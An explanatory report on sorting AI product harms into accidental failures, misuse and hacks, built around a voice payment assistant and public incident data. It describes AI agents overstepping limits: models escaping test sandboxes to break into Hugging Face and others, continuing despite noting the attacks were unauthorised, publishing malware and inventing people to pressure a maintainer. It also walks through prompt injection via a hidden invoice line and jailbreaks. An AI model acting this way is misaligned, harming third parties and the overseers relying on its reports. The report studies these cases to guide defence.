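# Accidental failures, misuse and hacking: three kinds of AI product risk and how to handle each

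## What the three categories are and why a product team separates them

An AI product is software that relies on a trained model, such as a chatbot, a transcription service or a program that scores job applicants. These products can harm people, and the teams that build them have reason to sort the harm by cause. An *accidental failure* is unintended harm caused by a product's error or malfunction. In *misuse*, a person with ordinary access uses the product to harm someone, against the provider's intentions. In a *hack*, an attacker subverts the product so that it acts against its owner or users, or leaks what it should protect.

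The three categories differ mainly in intent. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and grouped their causes by who, if anyone, meant to do harm. In an AI failure, nobody means to do harm. One of Hoffmann's examples is an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and made calculation errors for more than 19% of the people in the programme, and neither the agency nor the vendor found the problem until a lawsuit forced them to look. In misuse, only the user or operator means to do harm, as when members of the forum 4chan used a voice model from the company ElevenLabs in 2023 to fake hateful and violent speech by celebrities. In an attack on an AI system, the attacker means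 to do harm. For instance, experiments on Tesla's autopilot revealed flaws that an attacker could use to make the car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic.

People who come to AI from computer security tend to look for an attacker, but often there is none. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a blog post about incident reporting, compares AI products with lettuce, because a contaminated leaf can kill someone even when nobody has attacked the food supply.

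### The people involved

The European Union's AI Act defines two of the roles. According to the European Commission's page *Article 3*, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank that runs a chatbot for its customers is therefore a deployer, but a customer who asks the chatbot about his overdraft is not, because his use is personal.

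One organisation can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, develops ChatGPT and also runs it for the public. If OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, then in Hoffmann's terms OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the *users*. A *third party* is anyone the product affects who isn't using it on that occasion, such as the person who should have received a payment. An *attacker* is someone who sets out to subvert the product. A fraudster who signs up normally and uses the product without trying to subvert it is a user, not an attacker.

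The Act also uses "misuse" differently from this report. Its "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. This doesn't require ill will, so a confused customer's mistake can count.

### One wrong payment, three routes

Suppose a company sells a voice assistant for phones, and a bank offers it to customers as a way to pay. Ruth, one of the bank's customers, can tell the assistant to send money, and it reads her email to find and pay her bills. It can also speak any text in a person's voice, given a short recording of them, a feature the company advertises to parents who want to leave a bedtime story behind when they travel. One Friday, £500 goes from Ruth's account to someone who has no right to it.

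Companies are already building features that help with payments. PhonePe (2026), an Indian payments company, announced a feature in which the spoken request "Pay Hemanth 20 rupees" opens the payment screen with the recipient already selected, or shows every contact called Hemanth. In Britain, Starling Bank's new assistant organises bill payments from a voice or text prompt, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026).

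Ruth's assistant is an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending payments, rather than only answering questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that an agent directs its own actions toward a goal given to it from outside. This makes mistakes more serious for the bank, because an agent that gets a name wrong can pay the wrong person, while a chatbot would only print the wrong name.

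**The assistant mishears.** Ruth says "pay Hale five hundred pounds", meaning her landlord. The assistant hears "Hall" and pays a roofer of that name in her contacts. Nobody intended harm, and the product did not work as its makers intended, because the speech model got the name wrong. Ruth loses the money, at least until the roofer pays her back, and her landlord, a third party, goes without his rent.

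Chase's *A guide to voice banking and voice-activated payments* lists misinterpreted commands among the drawbacks. Showing a list of matching contacts, as PhonePe does, helps when Ruth knows two people called Hale, but it might not help here because the software would be looking up the wrong name.

An agent can also spend money by accident without mishearing anyone. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that Fowler asked for a price comparison and Operator placed a grocery order for $31.43, although OpenAI had said that Operator would ask the user to confirm any purchase. In Fowler's article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was looking into why the agent "occasionally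 doesn't send confirmations".

**A fraudster clones a voice.** A fraudster opens an ordinary account with the same provider, gives the voice feature a clip from a holiday video that Ruth's brother posted, and types a plea for help. Ruth's phone rings, and a caller who sounds like her brother says he has crashed a car, is in police custody and needs £500 now. She tells her assistant to pay the account the caller names. This time the assistant hears her correctly and makes the payment.

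Only the fraudster meant harm, not the provider, the bank or Ruth. The product also worked as built, since the voice feature produced a good likeness and the payment went where Ruth, the account owner, sent it. Improving the voice model would only have made the call more convincing. Ruth lost the money, and her brother was harmed too, because a stranger used his voice to rob his sister. Ruth was a user of the payment function but a third party to the voice feature, which the fraudster was using.

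The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns that a scammer needs only a voice-cloning program and a short audio clip taken from material online. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice cloning scam* (2026) describes a woman named Del Mastro who heard what sounded exactly like her daughter pleading for help. She sent the scammers $5,000 and never got it back.

The provider may have anticipated this and set the voice feature to refuse any voice whose owner has not agreed. The fraudster might then look for a *jailbreak*, which is input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. NIST classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own primary user, so this case is close to the border between misuse and hacking. The jailbreak does not change what happens to Ruth, since the fraudster still has to talk her into paying.

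**An attacker can give the assistant instructions without Ruth knowing.** He emails her an invoice with a hidden line, written in white text on a white background. The line tells any AI system that reads it to pay £500 to an account and not mention it. When Ruth asks the assistant to deal with her bills, it reads the hidden line and pays the £500.

This is a *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads make it obey an attacker instead of its user. (NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the hostile text.) OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, the emails that trick people into giving away passwords, and gives an example close to Ruth's. A user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and a message from an attacker gets the agent to search the mailbox for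 bank statements and send them to him. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack OpenAI produced in its own tests, in which an email with hidden instructions told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Because an agent can do many of the things its user can do, a successful attack could also transfer money.

The attacker intended the harm, and Ruth again bears the loss. It is harder to say whether the product worked as built. The mail reader read the mail, the model followed an instruction, and the payment function paid, so each part did its job even though the product as a whole acted against its owner. NIST traces many such attacks to the design of large language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who can supply data can also try to supply instructions. Websites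 have had a similar flaw for decades, in which a database runs commands that a visitor has typed into a form.

In security terms, Ruth's assistant has a *vulnerability*, a weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* collects official definitions, several of which are wider and include weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident. The wider definitions might be sensible, because the same weakness can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose an honest magazine publisher emails Ruth "Renew today: pay £500" and the assistant pays for a subscription she never wanted. That is an accidental failure, because nobody attacked the assistant. The category describes the event, and one weakness can cause events in more than one category.

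### Why one repair leaves the other routes open

On Ruth's bank statement, all three Fridays show £500 paid to the wrong person. A team that knew only this might well try to improve the speech recognition. That would get the landlord paid, but it wouldn't prevent the other two losses. After the fraudulent call, the assistant heard Ruth's order correctly and carried it out, and the invoice never went through the microphone. If the team instead required proof of consent before the voice feature copied anyone, the assistant would still confuse Hale with Hall and follow instructions in strangers' emails. If the team made the assistant ignore all instructions in emails, it would still mishear names and copy voices without consent.

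Hoffmann also argues that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about "integration harm", where a system works as intended in a setting that it does not suit. Performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures, but they do not correct the weaknesses of the people who are supposed to supervise the system. This does not mean that each category has its own remedy, because security work helps with both misuse and attacks. For example, a provider that watches for suspicious accounts may catch both the man who clones voices and the man who is trying out hostile invoices.

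Some measures span the categories in other ways. Suppose the assistant shows the payee's name and waits for Ruth to tap the screen. She may notice that the name is Hall, or that the invoice comes with an account she has never heard of. OpenAI has its agents pause for confirmation before steps such as a purchase, as one of its protections against prompt injection. But the screen is of little use against her brother's voice, because Ruth believes it and will tap. The safeguard can also fail by accident, without an attacker, as it did with the eggs. A team that files the confirmation screen under "security" and tests it only against hostile emails could miss that kind of failure.

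Hoffmann separates the categories because the right intervention depends on which actor intends the harm. This practical reason seems better than claiming that their remedies never overlap, since some do. If there is a fraudster or an attacker, a team can aim its measures at that person. After a mishearing there is no one to ban, so the team works on improving the product and getting Ruth her money back.

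Misuse is also hard to prevent because harmful and honest uses can look identical to the model. Hoffmann notes that a guardrail against phishing emails will probably block other emails too, since the model lacks the context to recognise malice. The provider of Ruth's assistant could end voice fraud through its product by removing the voice feature, but that would also end the bedtime stories. Correcting the speech model would not take a feature like this away from honest users.

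The team also needs different evidence for each category. If it plays ten thousand recorded commands to the assistant and counts how often the assistant gets the name wrong, it can estimate fairly well how often customers like Ruth will pay the wrong person. Testing the assistant on ten thousand ordinary invoices would reveal very little about hacks, because an attacker keeps rewriting a malicious invoice until it works.

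How a team should disclose a fault also depends on its category. The bank can warn all its customers that the assistant confuses similar names, because nobody can do much harm with that information. Publishing the exact wording of the invoice, however, could help attackers. The OECD post explains that security practice is to publicise a vulnerability freely once attackers widely know of it, but to lean towards keeping it quiet when very few people know, until the makers of the affected systems can repair them.

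## Deciding which category an incident belongs to

A product team usually learns of an incident through a complaint, a bill or an odd line in a log, and has to work back to the cause. The best first question is whether anyone meant to do harm.

- If a user meant harm and used the product as its provider offers it, the incident is misuse.
- If someone meant harm and subverted the product, the incident is a hack.
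- If the provider meant harm, none of the three categories fits. Hoffmann calls this *harm by design*.
- If nobody meant harm, treat the incident as an accidental failure. Then ask whether the system erred, whether the people supervising it failed to catch the error, or whether a working system did damage in a setting that didn't suit it.

The follow-up questions in the last case matter because the right repair depends on the answers. ETS, a company that runs an English test for people who want to live in Britain, used voice recognition to catch candidates who had sent someone else to sit the test. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two staff members had to agree before a test was invalidated, yet they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas based on their list. A better model would have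 helped, and so would a reviewer who noticed that 97% was implausibly high.

Police in Chicago installed microphones that detect gunfire. The system sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and they became slower to answer emergency calls. This could happen even if every detection were correct. Calling it an accidental "failure" is a bit of a stretch, since nothing malfunctioned, but nobody meant harm and there is no attacker to look for.

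### One jailbreak in four schemes

Researchers have published several schemes for sorting AI harms, and these schemes classify even simple cases differently. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write phishing emails for him to send. It refuses, he rewords his request until it complies, and a stranger who believes one of the emails loses her savings.

Hoffmann classifies jailbreaks as attacks on AI systems, but also allows an incident to have several causes and notes that people often attack a system to misuse it. The phishing case therefore counts as both an attack and misuse.

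Google DeepMind's researchers would probably call the phishing case misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, grouping together harms that similar measures would reduce. In misuse, a user sets the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not want, whereas in a mistake it does harm without knowing. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, where no single one is clearly at fault. The man with the phishing emails is a user with a harmful aim, and stronger safeguards on the deployed model are a measure against misuse.

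*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses only two categories, safety for unintended harm and security for intentional harm. It illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether the text has changed. An eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can attach a new checksum, so Alice needs a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

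On this view, the jailbreak is a security matter, but so is all other deliberate misuse. That is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security, which concerns attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The fraudster who cloned the voice of Ruth's brother used a feature the provider had given him, without attacking any of these.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from MIT, gathers 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. It codes the cause of each risk by entity (human or AI system), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The jailbreak, the cloned voice and the invoice with the hidden line are all human, intentional and post-deployment, so these codes can't separate misuse from hacks. A second list, of seven subject areas, does separate them, with one place for attacks on AI systems and another for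 fraud and scams, but the phishing case could go in either.

A product team can settle most such cases by asking who was harmed. The man who requested the phishing email used the chatbot to target an outsider, so the incident is misuse. If he had used the same wording to make the chatbot reveal other customers' conversations, it would have been a hack. The team can also record the jailbreak, since it should both ban the account and repair the safeguard.

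One event can also belong to different categories for different products, which then need quite different fixes. Suppose a fraudster uses a face-swapping app to pass a bank's selfie check as Ruth. For the app's maker this is misuse, because the app swapped faces as advertised. For the company that sells the identity check it is an attack, because someone gave the check a false input to cause an error.

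### Foreseeable misuse, carelessness and harm by design

The EU AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers incidents from more than one of these categories. Suppose Ruth's father asks the payment assistant how many of his tablets to take, and it gives him a dangerous dose. He is using it outside its intended purpose, in a way the provider could have foreseen, since people ask talking assistants about many things. The incident is still an accidental failure because he meant no harm. The use of the cloned voice was just as foreseeable, but it is misuse.

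A team can therefore use foreseeability to decide what to plan for and intent to decide what kind of plan it needs. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Hoffmann uses "misuse" more narrowly, leaving out cases without malice, such as a student who gets a chatbot to do his homework.

Incidents involving carelessness are harder to categorize. Hoffmann reports that US investigators looked at crashes involving driver-assistance systems and found many in which the system handed control back less than one second before impact. The crashes were unintentional, and a driver can't do much in under a second. The investigators also traced part of the problem to the manufacturers' design choices. Telling drivers to pay attention would therefore be a poor fix, even though the crashes are formally failures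 of human oversight because the drivers should have been supervising.

When the evidence doesn't show whether a developer meant harm, Hoffmann assumes it didn't, because outsiders rarely see how a company made its decisions. A team investigating its own product has less excuse for this assumption, because it can check its own emails to see whether anyone raised the problem before launch.

"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are a case of harm by design. The user does what the provider built the app for, so this is neither misuse nor hacking. Asking the provider for better safeguards is pointless when the harm is what it sells, and Hoffmann points to prohibition instead. Making the same picture with a general image generator whose provider forbids it is misuse. An outsider who sees only the picture often can't tell which happened, and Hoffmann could not tell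 in 48 of 200 sampled incidents.

Incidents involving respectable companies can belong to this category too. Hoffmann includes accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search results to favour their own products.

### When agents break in unprompted

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. These cases are hard to classify under any scheme that starts with a person's intent.

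On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reads much like any other report of a hack, except that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent. The agent accessed internal datasets and several credentials, and its activity log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent was running on. The company fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

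Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could exploit software, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

No person seems to have meant harm, so for OpenAI this was an accidental failure. For Hugging Face it was in practice a hack, because an outsider exploited vulnerabilities in its systems and the company needed the same repairs as after a human break-in. As with the face-swap, there are two products, and each gets its own label. Calling this a hack stretches the definition somewhat, since the definition assumes an attacker who set out to subvert the product, and here the attacker was software.

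The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI to write its explanations. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the breach to "malfunction or misuse". The entry dates from 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, when it was still reasonable to guess that a criminal had used an AI agent.

By late August OpenAI was calling the behaviour misaligned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it partly to the models' persistence on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on anyway. Others refused to take part.

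OpenAI also faulted itself for not applying its usual monitoring to this test. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. So the incident involved both a misaligned system and an ordinary lapse by the people running it.

Anthropic changed its mind more openly. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model that lets it act.) On this account,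 the models got into real systems that they believed were simulated.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after finding a fourth incident and running experiments on the earlier ones. In the most worrying incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The researchers restarted the run from chosen points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model still behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

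The researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the history of the run, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and faulted it for biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (1 September 2026) still describes a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

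The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise, so a misconfigured network can't explain the incident that followed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

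Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI accepts part of the blame. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

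AISI (2026) later treated the security of the test and the alignment of the model as separate contributing causes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Those attacks are hard to describe as mistakes about the facts.

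Other companies had similar incidents. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, by Ortutay for the Associated Press, lists a Google model that hacked three companies during a test and a Meta model that hacked one. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health statistics portal, and OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". Ortutay also reports that critics blame many of these events on the companies' poor security rather than on anything new about AI.

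### Misalignment as a fourth category

Those critics have a point. Anthropic itself believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. Lin and colleagues classify both misaligned objectives and software bugs under safety because nobody intends the harm they cause. A team could reasonably follow them and treat misalignment as a kind of accidental failure.

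Misalignment and ordinary error need different repairs. If the assistant pays Hall because it misheard "Hale", giving it the right name solves the problem. A misaligned system may do the wrong thing even with the right information. A rough test is therefore to correct the system's information, run it again and see whether it still does harm.

Anthropic's experiments come close to this. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic reports that the model attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7 therefore looks more like a system that made a reckless mistake, while Mythos 5 looks more like a misaligned system.

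Ordinary testing also works less well against misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that testing can greatly reduce mistakes because there is no adversary. A speech model mishears a recorded command about as often in a test as in Ruth's kitchen, but an agent that can reason about whether it is being tested might behave differently once deployed.

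Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

Misalignment should also be kept separate from misuse because fixing it can make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think this trade-off is avoidable in principle. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but a similar problem could arise on a smaller scale, since an assistant that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a fraudster.

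The coding scheme of Slattery and colleagues can cover all this without a new category. They call a risk intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and they allow the cause to be an AI system. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore count as intentional and AI-caused, whether or not software really has intentions.

A fourth category is worth adding for agents, though it would probably stay empty for a product that only transcribes speech or scores applications. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to make sure the rent gets paid today. She doesn't have enough in her account, so the assistant finds her brother's banking password in an old email and takes £500 from him. It heard her correctly, so better speech recognition would not help. No attacker was involved, and there is no one to ban. The team would have to restrict what the assistant can access, and check how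 it completes its tasks as well as whether it completes them.

### Degrees of intent

All these questions are based on the assumption that people either intend harm or don't, which Hoffmann accepts is too simple. Some harm is unforeseeable and some is plainly deliberate, but much of it falls between the two because a developer neglected to think about the consequences or recklessly disregarded them.

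In the agent break-ins, liability could depend on these degrees. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether OpenAI or Anthropic could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a model built to exploit software, with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world.

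This argument has a gap because that provision requires intentional access, even when the damage is only reckless. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a man named Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released his program onto a network, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its models in a closed environment. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

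Hoffmann's practical reply to the objection is that a category only has to lead the team to the right remedy. Hugging Face had to close the same hole whether OpenAI had been unlucky, careless or reckless. The degree of fault matters for blame and compensation, but a team can start repairs before anyone has settled it.

This reply seems right in most cases, but it fails where the remedy depends on the degree of intent. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that gave staff constantly changing shifts, often at short notice. Hoffmann assumes that the company failed to consider what its staff needed. If so, assessing the effects before launch might have prevented the harm. But if managers had known about the harm and preferred the savings, they would have learned nothing new from an assessment, and a regulator or a union would have had to get the schedule changed.

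A team should also be ready to reclassify an incident when the evidence changes. When Anthropic regarded its incidents as mainly operational, the obvious fix was to seal and monitor the test environments. After finding misalignment, it also added new pre-release tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

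## Estimating how often each kind of harm will happen

A team that can't fix everything at once needs some idea of how often each kind of harm will happen. Risk managers usually multiply the chance of a harm by how bad it would be. This works for accidental failures because their chance is fairly stable, but it works less well for misuse and hacks, where the chance depends on how many people want to do harm, how hard they try and how they respond to the product's defences.

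### Accidental failures

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose Ruth's assistant pays the wrong person once in every million payments. If customers make ten million payments a day, it will pay the wrong person about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. A small bank whose customers make 10,000 payments a day would see its first case after about 100 days, on average. Until then, it might think the assistant never makes this mistake.

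To use this formula, the team needs the failure rate. If the assistant gets 30 of 10,000 test commands wrong, the rate is about 0.3%. But if it gets none wrong, the team can't tell straight away whether the rate is very low or the team was lucky.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance that one test passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The team can then ask how high p could be before a perfect run became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where

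(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a product has no failures in n independent tests, the team can be 95% confident its failure rate is below about 3/n.

So 3,000 tests with no failures put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. At ten million payments a day, a rate just under that would still mean almost 10,000 wrong payments a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million tests with no failures. If one of the 3,000 tests failed, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 630.

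The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 30 people record 100 commands each, and the assistant struggles mainly with certain accents, the 3,000 recordings may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. Or suppose that in real use one command in 20 comes from a noisy kitchen, where the assistant gets one name in 50 wrong. Those errors alone would produce an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but a team that recorded all its tests in a quiet office would miss them.

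An average failure rate can also hide that some groups experience more failures than others. Hoffmann describes COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. A team can check for such differences by applying the rule of three to each group separately, but the limits will be much looser. If 150 of the 3,000 recordings come from people with a speech impediment, and the assistant gets all 150 right, its failure rate for these customers could still be as high as 2%.

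### Hacks

An attacker can keep sending hostile invoices until one works. Suppose each invoice has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant, independently of the others. The chance that 500 invoices all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. With 69 invoices, he has about a 50% chance.

This is the same arithmetic as the rule of three, except that the attacker is running the tests and wants a failure. If the team cuts the chance per try from 1% to 0.1%, 500 tries have only a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. But a program can write and send the invoices, so the attacker can make 5,000 tries and get back to 99%. Limiting the number of tries may help more. If the bank blocks a sender after ten failed invoices, an attacker with one address has less than a 10% chance, even at the original 1% per try. He would need 50 addresses to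 make 500 tries.

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who sends the same invoice 500 times may fail every time for the same reason. More often, the dependence probably helps the attacker, because he can learn from each failure what to change. He can also open his own account with the bank, practise on his own assistant, and send Ruth only the invoice that works. The bank would then see a single, successful attempt on Ruth's account.

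The input that finally works may be very strange. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case among new entries in the AI Incident Database. A test made up of ordinary requests to that bot would probably contain no Morse code.

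An attack may take weeks to find but only minutes to copy. Once someone publishes an invoice that works, people who could never have written it can use it, and it will probably work on many customers' assistants because they all run the same model. Suppose the bank has 200,000 customers with the assistant, and one in 100 of them receives the invoice and asks the assistant to pay it before the provider can repair the fault. If the invoice works half the time, there will be 1,000 thefts, perhaps within a week and after two years without any. The average over the whole period is about ten thefts a week, which is a poor estimate for any particular week.

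Hoffmann notes that a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones, and that hackers use dozens of prompting strategies to get language models to write malware and phishing emails. A yearly rate of hacks is therefore hard to estimate and not very useful. The team would do better to estimate how much effort a successful attack takes, how many customers it could reach, and how quickly the bank would notice.

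### Misuse

The amount of misuse depends on how many users want to do harm and how much the product adds to the means they already have. Hoffmann recommends testing whether a model can perform a harmful task and how well, focusing on how much it helps compared with existing methods.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voice feature has a million users and that one in 10,000 is a fraudster. These 100 fraudsters make 50 calls each per month, or 5,000 in total. If 1% of people would pay a caller who only claimed to be a relative, and 3% pay when the caller also sounds like that relative, the fraudsters defraud 150 people a month. About 50 of these would have lost their money anyway, so the product adds about 100 victims a month.

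This estimate could be too low, because a convincing voice may attract fraudsters who would never have tried the fraud with their own. It could also be too high, because if a rival's product copies voices equally well, fraudsters could switch to it and removing the feature would protect hardly anyone. Providers should be wary of this second argument, because if they all relied on it, none of them would remove the feature.

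The share of fraudsters can also change quickly. If another million parents sign up to record bedtime stories, the number of fraudsters may barely change. If word gets around that the provider never checks for consent, it could double in a month. Multiplying the number of users by last year's misuse rate would give the wrong answer in both cases. (Fraudsters are also so rare among users that a filter can easily flag more honest people than fraudsters.)

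Outsiders have even less data. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used public data to try to determine whether several AI harms were getting worse relative to exposure. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They classified the trend for voice-clone fraud, but only relative to the general population at risk. Nobody knows how many people the fraudsters actually targeted, because fraudsters don't disclose their activity and failed attempts go unreported.

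### What the incident records show

Teams often look to public incident databases for data. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies mainly on press reports. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 of its incidents by cause and found that AI failures contributed to 89, far more than any other cause. In 48 incidents, someone meant harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether the product had been misused or designed to cause it. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so AI failures probably contributed to between 38% and 51% of the incidents in the database.

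Misuse makes up a larger share of incidents in some newer counts. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents from May to November 2025, attributing 81 (61%) to misuse and 36 (27%) to unreliable outputs. But it counts prompt injection as misuse, so some of the 81 may be hacks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, which uses a language model to classify incidents, labels about half of them intentional.

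The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton groups 27 of these as scams and impersonation, 25 as political influence operations and 12 as sexual images and related abuse. These three groups are mostly deliberate harm and make up 43% of the total. Another 19 incidents involved errors in court filings, journalism and other formal documents, and 18 involved robotaxis, delivery robots and other systems in the physical world.

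Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 puts incidents involving AI agents in their own groups. In seven cases, agents or similar tools failed at ordinary work, including a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's production database. Five other cases involved adversarial use, such as a user who reportedly jailbroke the chatbot Claude to help steal Mexican government data. These numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

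### What developers expect

Developers seem to expect a different mix of harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, which are documents where developers describe a model and its limits. The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards, then compared these with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

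| Kind of harm | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the recorded harms. Academic and industry researchers came closer than developers, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks they named. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups overlook this kind of harm because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. Developers may also write more about model errors because they see them whenever they test a model, while they rarely meet the people who download it to commit fraud.

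The 4% figure doesn't measure what developers believe. About 85% of the risk sections in model cards had nothing substantive in them, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled, and most of the others repeated text from another card. The 22% figure may be too high, since journalists may prefer a story about a scam to one about a faulty model. But the gap between the two figures is wide enough that some of it is probably real. A team that lists its risks by asking its engineers what could go wrong should also ask someone who investigates fraud.

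### Why hacks rarely appear in the databases

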